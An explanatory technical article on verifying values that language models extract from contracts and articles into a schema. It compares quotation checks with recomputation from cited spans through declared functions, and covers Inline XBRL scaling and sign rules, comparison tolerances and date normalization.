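# Checking normalized and computed field values by recomputing them from cited text

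## What a recomputation check is and what it adds to a quotation check

People use language models to turn documents into structured data, such as contracts into rows of dates and amounts, or journal articles into rows of measurements. Many correct values in this data appear nowhere in the document. A contract may give a start date and a duration when the database needs an end date, or list several fees when the database needs a total. A recomputation check uses a program to test such values. With each value, the model submits the passages it used and the name of a fixed function that should turn those passages into the value. The program applies the function to the passages and compares the result with the submitted value.

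### Extraction to a schema

The wider task is extraction to a schema, which lists the data someone wants from a type of document. Each item is a field, a named slot with a data type and usually a description in plain language. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the schema to a coding sheet that defines each variable. *Problem Solved?* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025) writes the task as a function (D, S) → E, which takes documents D and a schema S and returns pairs of slots and values, where each value has the type that the schema sets for its slot. Models usually write the result in JSON, a text format of names and values that other software can read.

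Take a short contract, invented for illustration:

> Consulting Agreement dated 3 March 2025 between Nordhaven A/S (the Client) and J. Ortega (the Consultant). The services start on 1 April 2025 and run for eighteen months. Fees, in EUR thousands: design 12.4; implementation 31.7; support 6.2. The parties may renew this agreement by mutual written consent.

A schema for it might have five fields. The fields `start_date` and `end_date` hold the first and last days of the services, and `total_fee_eur` holds the sum of the fees in euros. The field `client_id` holds the client's number in the record-keeper's own table, which lists Nordhaven A/S as C-0417. The last field, `renewal_risk`, is an estimate (low, medium or high) of the risk that the client will not renew. A good record would be:

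```
{
  "start_date": "2025-04-01",
  "end_date": "2026-09-30",
  "total_fee_eur": 50300,
  "client_id": "C-0417",
  "renewal_risk": "medium"
}
```

The end date follows the convention that the services stop on the last day of the eighteenth month. "Medium" is only a defensible reading of the renewal clause.

A span is a stretch of the source document identified by its exact position. Counting characters from zero, the words "3 March 2025" fill positions 27 to 38 of the contract. The position is needed because text can repeat, as "2025" does in these lines, and only the position shows which date each "2025" belongs to. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* describes a software library that maps every extracted item to its character offsets in the source.

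### Valid records with false values

A program can test whether a record parses as JSON and fits its schema without opening the document, so the test cannot distinguish a true value from a false one. The Nordhaven record would still pass if 50300 were changed to 40300.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 21 models produced valid JSON with how often their values exactly matched the expected ones. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 99.3% on the first measure and 79.8% on the second. In one example, a record gives the occupation "American country music artist" where the source supports only "country music artist". Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which also counts "United States" in place of "American" as an error. Forcing the output into the schema does not remove the gap and may widen it. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*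 (2026) cites measurements in which hard schema constraints increased both validity and the number of valid records with wrong answers.

Invalid records can still hold true values. *PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) describes strict parsers discarding correct extractions because the model had wrapped its JSON in a sentence or a code fence.

### The quotation check

To test whether a value is true, a checker has to go back to the document. The simplest way is a quotation check, which tests whether some text occurs verbatim in the document. The text can be the value itself or the passage that the model cites as evidence for it.

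Searching the contract for each value rejects all five values in the Nordhaven record, although at least four of them are correct. The contract has "1 April 2025", not 2025-04-01. It lists fees without a total, and it contains no end date, client number or risk rating.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the software vendor FlowX.AI, calls a value with no match in the source "the strongest possible hallucination signal". That is reasonable for a policy number, which a model should copy, but one would expect a computed value to be absent from the text.

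Even in fields meant for copying, a value that a quotation check can't find in the source usually isn't invented. *Hybrid Generative-Tagging Decoding for Efficient Product Attribute-Value Extraction* (2026) reports a search of product descriptions that ignored capitalization and punctuation but still flagged 3.0% of one model's values as missing from the source. A manual audit of 125 flagged values found about five that were invented, which puts the true fabrication rate near 0.12% of all the model's values. Most of the other flags were false alarms caused by reformatting and unit conversion, such as "5 Lb" becoming "5 LB (2.27kg)".

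How often an extracted value appears verbatim in the source depends on the field. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of extraction from chemistry articles, 216 of 235 numeric values occurred verbatim, but only 81.4% of compound names did; most of the remaining names were normalized forms or expanded abbreviations. Another 15 of the numbers appeared in the article and would pass a plain text search, but the model had assigned them to the wrong field.

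Searching for the cited passage has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't check the value. Every citation for the Nordhaven record passes, since "eighteen months" and "12.4" are in the contract, but they would also pass if the model had written 2027-09-30 as the end date. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, ran this search on 5.4 million quotations in a database of plant and animal traits and found 90.12% of them verbatim in the source text. Wang says this does not show that a quotation supports its value, or that the value is correct. Checking for support took a separate audit of 100 rows, in which every quotation supported its value.

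Some systems loosen the search instead. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) searches each article on solar cells for an extracted number in several forms: as written, rounded to an integer, as a fraction, or in a scaled unit, so that 0.548 volts passes if the article prints 548. It deletes any number it cannot find. This kind of rule allows for unit changes, but it would still reject 50300, because the scaled figure 50.3 isn't in the contract either. The search could also try sums, but checking every combination of numbers on a page would produce many coincidental matches.

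### The recomputation check

A recomputation check replaces the search with a declaration. The model names particular spans and one declared transformation, meaning a deterministic function together with its parameters, and the checker runs that function and no other. The rule is:

**accept v if f(spans, parameters) matches v under the comparison rule**

Here v is the submitted value and f is the declared function. The comparison rule defines when two values count as equal. It might require them to be identical, or only to agree to the nearest euro.

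| Field | Submitted value | Cited text | Declared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `start_date` | 2025-04-01 | "1 April 2025" | read the date, write it as year-month-day |
| `end_date` | 2026-09-30 | "1 April 2025", "eighteen months" | add the months, go back one day |
| `total_fee_eur` | 50300 | "in EUR thousands", "12.4", "31.7", "6.2" | add the amounts, multiply by 1,000 |
| `client_id` | C-0417 | "Nordhaven A/S" | look the name up in the client table |
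| `renewal_risk` | medium | "may renew this agreement by mutual written consent" | none |

For the fee, the checker computes 12.4 + 31.7 + 6.2 = 50.3, multiplies by 1,000 and gets 50300, which matches the submitted value. If the model had submitted 51300 with the same evidence, the search for cited passages would have accepted it, but recomputation would have rejected it. Four fields that failed the search for values pass recomputation. The risk rating is a judged field, meaning that its value requires an inference that no function on the checker's list captures, so recomputation can't check it.

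Recomputation checks resemble several existing methods. Inline XBRL, a format for machine-readable company reports, attaches declared transformations to printed figures. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that a chatbot's display mark a number as verified only if it matches a cited database entry under a declared rule, such as exact equality, rounding or a change of scale. For example, if the rule is rounding to the nearest integer, a displayed 6% matches a recorded growth rate of 5.7%. *PaperAnchor* (2026) is closer to recomputation. An agent writing a research paper attaches a small recipe to each number it adds or changes, and a checker reruns the recipe on the project's data. If the number does not follow from the data, the verdict includes the value that does.

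A pass shows only that applying f to the cited text gives v. The model may still have cited the wrong spans or used the wrong function. If it cites "3 March 2025", the date of the agreement, as evidence for `start_date` and submits 2025-03-03, the function reads the date correctly and the values match, so the checker accepts a start date that is four weeks early. If the model adds the three fees but leaves out the multiplication, the checker repeats the mistake and also gets 50.3, so the wrong value passes.

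*LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, scores these two faults separately, with different labels for wrong evidence and a wrong formula. It can do so because its test set includes the correct evidence and formula for each case. Without them, the checker has only the model's account of where the value came from. Solatorio describes the same limit, noting that verifying a number does not guarantee that the data is true or that the model's reasoning is sound.

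A failure is ambiguous too. If the model submits the correct total, 50300, but doesn't cite the support fee, the recomputed total is 44100 and the check fails. The checker has falsely rejected the value, but it has found a real defect in the evidence.

### Checks with and without a reference answer

Evaluators usually score extraction by comparing each value with a reference answer, the value that annotators have established for that field. This comparison exposes the early start date, however tidy the derivation behind it. Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named ExtractBench, make it in quite different ways.

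*ExtractBench*, by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at Contextual AI (2026), is a benchmark of 35 PDF documents with human labels for 12,867 fields. The schema specifies a metric for each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by 0.1%, and a language model judges whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. Under such a schema, `total_fee_eur` would pass if it were within about 50 euros of 50300, while `client_id` would have to match exactly.

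The choice of metric can largely determine the result. On sports results, 90% of outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low pass rate partly to scoring each list as a whole, which penalizes a difference in structure even when most individual values are right. Across all document types, 72.9% of fields in valid outputs passed, but this figure is skewed towards the easier documents.

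*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) applies a much more uniform rule to 370 business documents. It converts dates to ISO form (year-month-day), collapses spaces in text, and otherwise requires exact equality, with few exceptions and no numeric tolerance. Its reference answers come from several sources. People verified the scanned forms, while many values in other documents come from agreement between extraction systems.

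The benchmark also scores evidence, counting a field as grounded only if its value is correct and the box the system draws around the source shares with the true box at least half of the area the two cover together. The benchmark comes from the vendor LlamaIndex, whose own product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, ranks first, so the ranking calls for some caution, although the data and scoring code are public.

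The winning product scored 95.6 out of 100 for values, 84.9 for finding the right page and 46.4 for word-level evidence, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Drawing a tight box is harder than citing a span of text, so the low score does not apply directly to spans. It is still a concern for recomputation, which works only as well as the citations it receives. Box scoring also suits computed values poorly, because no single box on the page contains 50300.

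Reference answers take a long time to produce, and they exist only for documents that someone has annotated. Ferguson and colleagues report that annotating each company filing took eight hours. People also make mistakes. In the solar-cell project, only 82.2% of 40,640 manually entered records satisfied the formula that relates a cell's efficiency to its current, voltage and fill factor, though some mismatches may come from averaging over several devices.

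A recomputation check needs no reference answer, so it can run on a new contract as soon as it arrives. Checks on a document's internal consistency don't need one either. For example, *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses the requirement that budget columns add up to the printed totals to locate extraction errors without knowing the correct figures in advance.

*NumTrace* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It records an exact span and a replayable derivation for every number in a financial analyst agent's report, then compares the numbers with reference answers that the agent never sees. The comparison catches the start date taken from the wrong line, and the recorded spans help locate the error.

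The recomputation check has three main uses. In evaluation, the share of values that pass gives a partial score for documents without reference answers. In production, the check sends failing values to a person or keeps them out of the database, much as *VeriFin* (2026) abstains from verifying a financial claim when no authority fixes the formula. In reinforcement learning, it can supply a reward on unannotated documents, whereas the rewards in *EAGER* (2026) and *SO-Bench* (2025) depend largely on comparison with annotated answers.

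## The record a model submits and how the checker replays it

For each field, the model submits a derivation record containing a value, the cited spans, the name of a function and the function's parameters. The checker replays the record by repeating the calculation on its own copy of the document.

### The derivation record

For `total_fee_eur` in the Nordhaven contract, the record could look like this:

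```
{
  "field": "total_fee_eur",
  "value": 50300,
  "spans": [
    {"id": "s1", "start": 177, "end": 192, "text": "in EUR thousands"},
    {"id": "s2", "start": 202, "end": 205, "text": "12.4"},
    {"id": "s3", "start": 223, "end": 226, "text": "31.7"},
    {"id": "s4", "start": 237, "end": 239, "text": "6.2"}
  ],
  "function": "sum_and_scale",
  "parameters": {
    "amounts": ["s2", "s3", "s4"],
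    "scale": {"value": 1000, "cited_in": "s1"},
    "decimal_mark": {"value": ".", "fixed_by": "schema"}
  }
}
```

The number after `end` is the position of the span's last character. The record also quotes the text at those positions, so the checker can test whether the two match. The function `sum_and_scale`, invented for this example, adds the amounts and multiplies the total by the scale. The words "in EUR thousands" support the scale of 1,000, and the schema sets the full stop as the decimal mark for every contract in the collection.

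The replay also depends on which versions of the document and the function registry the checker uses. The software that runs the model should add both versions to the record. For the document, it can store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes.

### Replaying the record

The checker works through the record in seven steps:

1. Take the characters at each span's position in the stored document and compare them with the quoted text.
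2. Look up the function in the registry, whose entry lists the inputs and their types.
3. Parse each span into the type that the function expects, so that the text "12.4" becomes the decimal number 12.4.
4. Check that the schema fixes each parameter or that a cited span supports it.
5. Execute the function: (12.4 + 31.7 + 6.2) × 1,000 = 50300.
6. Compare the result with the submitted value under the field's comparison rule.
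7. Return "pass" if the two match, "fail" if they differ, and "cannot run" if the replay stopped before the comparison.

A "fail" means that the value and its derivation disagree. "Cannot run" may only mean that the registry lacks a function or that a file conversion moved the text. The value should not pass in either case, but counting the two verdicts separately helps, because a sudden rise in "cannot run" is probably caused by a problem in the software around the model.

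Spans can be wrong even when the model has read the contract correctly. Language models are unreliable at counting characters, and conventions differ on where a span ends. Many programming languages use the position after the last character, so "12.4" would run from 202 to 206. Converting the same PDF again with newer software can also add a line break near the top, which shifts every later span by one.

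In a sturdier design, the model supplies only the quotation and the checker finds its position. This works for "31.7", which occurs once in the contract. But "2025" occurs at positions 35 and 137, so the model has to quote more text, such as "1 April 2025", or specify which occurrence to use. If the quotation is still ambiguous, the checker should return "cannot run" rather than take the first match, which for "2025" is the year in the date of the agreement.

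Errors in optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text, are harder to notice because the checker recomputes values from the stored text, which may differ from the page. Suppose the OCR software drops the decimal point from "12.4". A model that reads the stored text will cite "124" and submit 161900, and the checker will pass it. A model that reads the page image will quote "12.4" correctly and get "cannot run".

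Parsing can cause similar errors. If the printed contract had a footnote mark after the design fee, a converter might flatten "12.4" and a superscript 1 into "12.41", which is still a valid number but changes the total to 50310. Tables also use dashes for zero and brackets that may or may not mean a negative amount.

Without the parameter check, a model could write any scale, or put the answer itself in a parameter. The check also makes it harder to leave out the multiplication. If `sum_and_scale` requires a scale, the model has to state one, and the replay stops if the model gives a scale of 1 and cites "in EUR thousands" for it. The replay should also stop if the model gives a scale of 1 with no citation, unless the schema explicitly allows that default.

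The execution step can cause a false reject because most programming languages store decimals in binary by default, and 12.4 has no exact binary form. Adding the three fees in order this way gives 50.300000000000004, and multiplying that sum by 1,000 gives 50300.00000000001. A rule that requires exact equality would then reject the correct total. Decimal arithmetic, which most languages offer as a library, gives exactly 50300.

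### A closed registry or free code

The checker could instead run a short program that the model writes for each value. Such programs cover far more cases than a registry of functions. For example, if a contract raises a monthly fee by 2% every January, a few lines of code can total the fee over eighteen months. A registry with no function for stepped fees would return "cannot run" even if the model's total were correct.

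That flexibility creates a security risk. A document can contain text that someone planted to steer the model, so the checker has to treat the model's program as hostile. It must run the program without access to the network or other files, and limit its time and memory. Registry functions carry much less risk, because the document supplies only their inputs.

A registry also makes audits easier. An accountant can read `sum_and_scale` and its test cases once, then follow any record that uses it. With free-form code, the accountant has to read a new program for every value, because the program could ignore its inputs and return 50300.

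Free code may also give different results on different machines. In Python 3.11, the expression `sum([12.4, 31.7, 6.2]) * 1000` gives 50300.00000000001. Python 3.12 adds floating-point numbers more accurately, and on most systems the same line gives 50300.0. If the checker requires exact equality, upgrading Python would turn a failure into a pass with no change to the contract, the model or the program. Registry functions can have this problem too, but their maintainers can fix it in one place and record the change.

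A registry can recover some of the lost coverage by letting the model combine functions, for instance by multiplying a cited amount by a cited percentage and adding the result to another amount. Someone has still reviewed every function used. For most production systems, this is probably better than allowing free code. Free code remains useful offline, where running it on values that returned "cannot run" shows which functions the registry lacks.

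### Inline XBRL

Companies have filed reports built on a closed registry for years. XBRL (Extensible Business Reporting Language) is a standard for machine-readable business reports, and the consortium XBRL International maintains it. Inline XBRL places the XBRL tags inside the web page that people read, so that one file serves both people and software. An invented example of a tagged number:

```
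<ix:nonFraction name="ex:Revenue" contextRef="FY2025" unitRef="EUR"
  decimals="-6" format="ixt:numdotdecimal" scale="6">12</ix:nonFraction> million
```

A browser shows "12 million". To get the value, software takes the displayed "12" and performs the operations that the tag declares. XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 1* (2013), the format's specification, defines the result as follows:

**value = format(displayed text) × 10^scale, with the sign reversed if the tag has a sign attribute**

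The format is a rule from a public registry. Here `numdotdecimal` reads a number that uses a dot as its decimal mark, and the scale of 6 then gives 12 × 10^6 = 12,000,000. A scale can also be negative. With a scale of −2, the "15" in "15%" becomes 0.15.

Dates need only a format. XBRL International's introductory guide, *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), tags "July 14, 1789" with the rule `datelongus`, which reads a month name, day and year in American order and outputs 1789-07-14.

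The first registry, from 2010, had 24 rules. The version that XBRL International (2015) published has 31, including rules for Danish month names, Indian digit grouping and Japanese era dates. Version 5 added Welsh dates and apostrophes as thousands separators (XBRL International, *Updating the Transformation Rules that keep Inline XBRL data comparable*, 2022). The list grows slowly, and because it is closed, filers cannot use the registry to tag a notation until a version includes it.

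#### Why names keep their meaning

The specification requires a rule with a given name to do the same thing in every version of the registry. A filing contains the displayed text and the name of the rule, and software recomputes the value each time it reads the file. If a new version redefined a rule, every old filing that used it could therefore yield different data, even though nobody had edited the filing.

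Each version of the list has an identifier that includes its publication date, and filings refer to that identifier. The 2015 version uses `datemonthdayyearen` instead of `datelongus` for the same kind of date, but a filing that points to the 2010 version still resolves.

The guarantee has a small gap because XBRL International can correct mistakes in a published version without changing its identifier. It did so in 2019 when it reissued the 2011 registry, *XII Transformation Registry 2*. A checker that must reproduce old verdicts exactly should therefore also record which build of the registry code it ran.

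#### Why no rule may change a sign

No format rule may output a negative number. Any minus sign or bracket stays outside the tagged text, and only the tag's sign attribute can make the value negative.

Converting every bracketed number into a negative one would often be wrong, because companies use brackets to show how an amount affects a total. *ESEF Errors and Common Pitfalls* (Ramanan, 2021) gives the example of interest paid, which a cash flow statement shows as negative because it reduces the total. The data item "Interest Paid" already means money going out, so its value has to be positive. A negative value would mean that the company had received interest. With the separate attribute, the person tagging the report has to decide the sign, and an auditor can check that decision in one place.

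Likewise, if a model's derivation record used a function called `read_amount` that silently turned brackets into minus signs, the parsing step would hide a judgement about the field.

#### What the format does not derive from the text

In Inline XBRL, unlike in a recomputation check, the filer submits no separate value. The value is whatever the declared operations produce, so software has nothing to compare it with. A model could also submit only spans and a function, leaving the arithmetic to the program. This would remove the model's calculation errors, but also the comparison that can reveal a missing citation. If the model omitted the citation for the support fee, the program would compute 44100 and store it in the database, with no submitted 50300 to show the mismatch.

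Some tagged facts have no displayed text. A filer may put them in a hidden part of the file, which has legitimate uses, such as recording one displayed figure under two data items. A filer can also leave a displayed total untagged and split it into hidden facts that add up to it, although some regulators would not accept this. XBRL International's guide warns that someone could hide data deliberately, and says that software that reads the files should let users inspect the hidden part.

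The format also cannot compute a reporting period from a column heading such as "Year ended 31 December 2025". The filer enters the dates separately, and each tag refers to them by a label, like `FY2025` in the example above.

A few rules return the same value for any text. The 2015 registry has one rule that turns any string into "true" and another that turns any string into "false". These rules are convenient when a report expresses a yes-or-no answer in a long sentence, but the displayed words then have no effect on the value.

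### Scale and sign errors in filings

The scale is also the filer's claim. In the revenue example, the word "million" is outside the tag, and the software that computes the value doesn't check the scale against that word. In some real filings, the scale doesn't match the text.

In July 2025, XBRL US (2025), the standard's organization in the United States, passed on a notice from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who had reviewed how annual reports for fiscal 2024 tagged the public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. One company displayed $78 million but tagged $78. A tag on "78" with a scale of 0 instead of 6 would produce this result, and every operation in the replay would run without raising an error.

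The problem has lasted for years. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a filing that displayed $800 million but had $8 billion in its data. The 2025 notice also describes date errors in which some companies displayed the float as of the end of their second quarter but tagged it with the end of the fiscal year. These mismatches are possible because the format doesn't derive periods from the text.

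Figures on how common these errors are tend to be old. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, from 2014, reports sign errors in about 50% of SEC filings and scale errors in about 8% to 12%. The SEC did not yet require the inline format then, so these rates are weak evidence of how well it works. They do suggest that people who tag reports find signs harder than scales, which fits Ramanan's explanation.

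Public validation rules seem to have reduced errors. They test whether a value is plausible for its data item, for instance by flagging a negative number where only a positive one makes sense. XBRL US (2016) reported that the errors covered by its first set of rules fell 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. XBRL US (2024) still counted negative-value errors among the most common, though they had declined. A different kind of check tests whether totals add up. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) found that 87.7% of 104,408 declared totals in annual reports added up exactly.

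A plausibility rule can also expose a mistake it doesn't test for. In one European report that Ramanan examined, a warning about a negative value for dividends received revealed that the figure was a payment out, reported under the wrong data item. But such rules cannot catch every sign error, because items such as "Profit (Loss)" can correctly be positive or negative.

When a language model submits the record, the checker should require a citation for the scale, such as "in EUR thousands" in the fee record, and compare the cited words with the number. The schema should also state which values are possible, so that a negative `total_fee_eur` fails even if the derivation replays correctly.

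### When two values count as equal

Proof-Carrying Numbers, a World Bank project that Solatorio described in September 2025, has the clearest set of comparison rules. It checks a chatbot's numbers against a database of structured claims, each of which gives an indicator, an entity, a date, a value and a unit. For example, one claim gives the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024 as 5.7%.

The entries come with types and units, so the verifier doesn't need to find spans and has little text to parse. It also does no arithmetic on the entries. Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work and suggests checking them by running deterministic functions over several claims. A recomputation check runs such functions over spans.

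The verifier fails closed, which means a number counts as unverified unless a check succeeds. A number gets no verification mark if it has no claim attached, refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. The software that displays the answer adds the mark, a point emphasized in the Solatorio code published by the World Bank, so the model cannot produce it by writing "verified" or a tick in its text. Likewise, a derivation record that the checker cannot run does not pass.

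Solatorio defines four comparison rules. In the table, v is the displayed number and c is the value in the claim.

| Rule | Accepts v if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = c | 5.7 against 5.7 |
| Rounded to d decimals | round(v) = round(c), both to d decimals | 6 against 5.7, with d = 0 |
| Alias | v × s = c for some permitted scale s | 50.3 against 50300, with s = 1,000 |
| Tolerance with a qualifier | v is within a set absolute or relative distance of c, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 6" against 5.7, with a distance of 0.5 |

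The exact rule is right for an identifier or a drug dose, but it is often too strict for displayed numbers. In Solatorio's demonstration, the verifier flagged the chatbot's figure of 5.69% because the database held 5.69201612823412.

#### The rounding rule

The rounded rule accepts too much because it rounds both numbers. At d = 0, which rounds to whole numbers, 5.7 and 6.4 both become 6, so a chatbot that wrote 6.4% would get a verified mark when the true figure is 5.7%. In general, the two numbers can differ by almost one unit in the last place that the rule keeps, as 5.5 and 6.49 do at d = 0.

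The repair is to round only the source value, to the precision that the model reported:

**accept v if v = round(c, d), where d is the number of decimals in v**

Under this rule, a submitted value of 6 still passes when the recomputed value is 5.7, because 5.7 rounds to 6. The checker rejects a submitted value of 6.4 because it has one decimal place, and 5.7 rounded to one decimal place is still 5.7.

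The repaired rule requires the schema to set a minimum precision. Otherwise, a model could pass by reporting very coarse numbers. The checker also has to know how many decimals the model wrote, but many programs read 6.0 and 6 in a JSON file as the same number. Storing the value as text, or storing its precision in a separate slot, avoids this problem.

#### Aliases and tolerances

The alias rule suits prose, where a reader sees "50.3 thousand", but it is dangerous for a database field with a fixed unit. Read literally, the formula accepts 50.3 for `total_fee_eur` because 50.3 × 1,000 = 50300, so it misses the error a model makes when it leaves out the multiplication. A derivation record should include the scale among the function's parameters, where the model has to cite it, and the comparison rule should not rescale values.

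Tolerances can also hide small misreadings. The 0.1% tolerance in Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark is wide enough to accept 50310, the total produced by a stray footnote mark. A tolerance has no benefit when the calculation is exact, as with a sum of fees. It makes more sense when the source itself is approximate, and Solatorio accounts for this by requiring a word such as "about". A database field has no room for that word, so a schema that permits tolerances should include a flag for approximate values.

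#### Stricter and looser rules

Solatorio also proves that making a comparison rule stricter never adds to the set of accepted numbers. This follows from the definition, since a rule counts as stricter only if everything it accepts also passes the looser one. So if a system offers strict and tolerant settings, a user who switches to the strict one will never see a newly verified number.

To be looser in Solatorio's sense than a setting that rounds to one decimal, a setting that rounds to whole numbers must also permit rounding to one decimal. Otherwise, when the checker rounds both values, it can reject pairs that match at one decimal. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 both round to 5.5 at one decimal, but they round to 5 and 6 as whole numbers.

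The repaired rule avoids this problem because lowering the minimum precision adds coarser forms of the source value to the accepted set without removing any. A checker can then try the settings from strictest to loosest and store the first setting that each value passes alongside that value. People who use the data can later choose their own cutoff without running the model again.

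## Dates and durations

The Nordhaven contract prints its start date in full, so a function needs only the text "1 April 2025" and the language of the month names to produce 2025-04-01. Other dates depend on information that the cited words don't contain. "03/04/2025" may mean 3 April or 4 March, "spring 2024" doesn't specify a day, and "three days ago" depends on which day it is counted from. A checker can recompute such dates only if the derivation record includes the missing information as a parameter and a cited span or the schema supports that parameter.

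### Ambiguous and partial dates

A numeric date is ambiguous when the day and month are different numbers no higher than 12, which is true of 132 days a year. Ordinary date software guesses the order. For example, the Python library dateparser reads "02-03-2016" as 3 February because it treats the text as English and puts the month first, but it reads "le 02-03-2016" as 2 March because "le" is French. It doesn't switch to day-first order for British English, so a contract from London needs an explicit day-first setting.

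Even with the order set to month-day-year, dateparser can return 13 December 2010 for "13/12/10", since there is no thirteenth month. In a table of dates, it could therefore read some rows month-first and others day-first without raising an error. The library's strictest setting returns nothing for "13/12/10", and a checker should return "cannot run" for such a date.

The schema can fix the order of day and month for a whole collection, such as all contracts from one Danish office. The model can also cite another date in the same contract, such as "25/04/2025", as evidence for day-first order, assuming the author used one order throughout. Without either kind of support, the value should not pass. The grader in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts every valid reading of an ambiguous date. That is fair for testing whether a model knows the formats,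 but in a database it would let through a start date that is thirty days off.

Software may fill in the missing part of a partial date. By default, dateparser fills in a missing day with the current day of the month, so "March 2025" becomes 5 March if the program runs on the 5th and 6 March if it runs a day later. Storing only what the source gives, such as 2025-03, is safer. Seasons can also be stored as codes. *TEMPS* (2026), a paper on searching text by time, writes summer 2023 as 2023-SU in the annotation standard TimeML. The format in Dublin Core's *Extended Date/Time Format* writes spring 2024 as 2024-21. This format also covers uncertain, approximate and incomplete dates, and has been part of the ISO date standard since 2019.

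If a field requires a full date but the cited text gives only "spring 2024", the schema has to specify which day of spring to use and in which hemisphere. Spring 2024 began in March in Denmark and in September in Australia.

### Relative dates and their anchors

An anchor date is the date a relative expression is counted from. Unless the user sets one, dateparser counts from the moment the program runs, so the same record can give a different date every day. The checker has to take the anchor from the derivation record instead.

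For some documents, the schema can specify the anchor date. In *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) extracted instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks" from doctors' notes. A small language model marked each test and time phrase and linked them, and fixed code then counted forward from the visit date. The system's F1 score on test-date pairs, which combines precision and recall, was 0.997 for familiar types of test and 0.986 for types absent from its training data. Models that wrote the dates themselves recognized nearly all the tests but scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on the pairs.

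That gap probably overstates the benefit today. The direct models were GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B, both weak by current standards, and the notes were synthetic. Each note also came with its visit date, so the task didn't include finding the anchor date.

Finding the anchor is harder in narrative text. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a heuristic to count time expressions around 7,627 events. Only 4.1% of the events shared a sentence with an absolute date, while 58.0% shared one with a relative cue. The anchor will therefore often be in another sentence, which the derivation record has to cite. The anchor may also have to be derived. "Two weeks after the operation" requires the date of the operation, which the note may give only as "last Tuesday".

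People also disagree about anchors. For *A Semantically Compositional Annotation Scheme for Time Normalization* (2016), Bethard and Parker had two students annotate the same news articles. In one article, a diplomat "said" something about "the incidents of Aug. 7". One student counted back from the date of the article and the other from the moment of speaking. Bethard and Parker consider the moment of speaking correct, because the diplomat could have spoken years before the article appeared. The choice of anchor also affects models. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), swapping the dates assigned to web pages lowered five models' accuracy by 31.6 to 53.1 points in one test.

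### Time expressions as operators

Time normalization turns phrases such as "three days ago" into dates, and programs did it long before language models. HeidelTime and SUTime, two widely used systems, rely on rules that experts wrote. *Automatic Rule Generation for Time Expression Normalization* (2021) describes how SUTime matches patterns over words, extends them to longer strings, and then composes and filters those strings to get a value.

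Both systems write their results in ISO-TimeML, which gives each phrase a single value, such as 1996 for "the following year". Bethard and Parker list three weaknesses of that format:

- It struggles with times that don't fill one calendar unit, such as "the past three summers".
- It can count from another time but not from an event, so it has no way to express "three weeks postoperative".
- It doesn't record how the parts of a phrase combine, although "following" does the same job in "the following year" and "the following Tuesday".

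An alternative, SCATE (Semantically Compositional Annotation of Temporal Expressions), builds the meaning of a time expression from smaller parts. An interval is a stretch of the timeline that includes its start and excludes its end, so the year 1990 is [1990-01-01, 1991-01-01). A repeating interval is a sequence of intervals, like all Fridays or all summers. A period is an amount of time with no fixed position on the timeline, like ten weeks. Eighteen operators combine these parts.

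Take "the previous summer", spoken on 14 February 1912. The operator LAST takes an anchor interval [t₁, t₂) and a repeating interval R:

**LAST([t₁, t₂), R) = the latest [s, e) in R with e ≤ t₁**

t₁ is 1912-02-14, and R contains every summer, each running from 1 June up to but not including 1 September. The summer of 1912 ends too late to qualify, so the latest one that does is [1911-06-01, 1911-09-01).

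"Three days ago" uses BEFORE, which moves the anchor back by a period Δ:

**BEFORE([t₁, t₂), Δ) = [t₁ − Δ, t₂ − Δ)**

If someone says "three days ago" on 25 August 2024, the anchor is [2024-08-25, 2024-08-26) and the phrase refers to [2024-08-22, 2024-08-23), the single day 22 August. LAST can also take a period Δ, in which case it returns the whole stretch leading up to the anchor, [t₁ − Δ, t₁), where t₁ is the start of the anchor. For "over the past three days", this gives 22 to 24 August.

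### Writing code instead of dates

*A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turned SCATE into a Python library. A model writes an expression such as `Last(Interval.of(1912, 2, 14), Summer())`, and the library computes the interval. This is close to a declared transformation, with the operators as the function registry and the anchor as an explicit argument.

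The experiment used news text with 557 annotated pieces of SCATE code for training and 313 for testing. A model scored a point only if it found the time expression and its answer matched the annotated interval exactly.

| Model | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | intervals, written directly | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 | SCATE code | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | SCATE code | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the 557 human annotations | SCATE code | 0.01 |
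| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 8,583 pieces of code from Claude 3.7 | SCATE code | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on both | SCATE code | 0.59 |

Some of the 11-point difference between code and intervals may come from the extra guidance in the code prompt, a long manual that also explained which words count as part of a time expression. The prompt for intervals had only a few examples. The fine-tuned model, which has only half a billion parameters, may likewise have beaten Claude partly by learning the annotators' habits.

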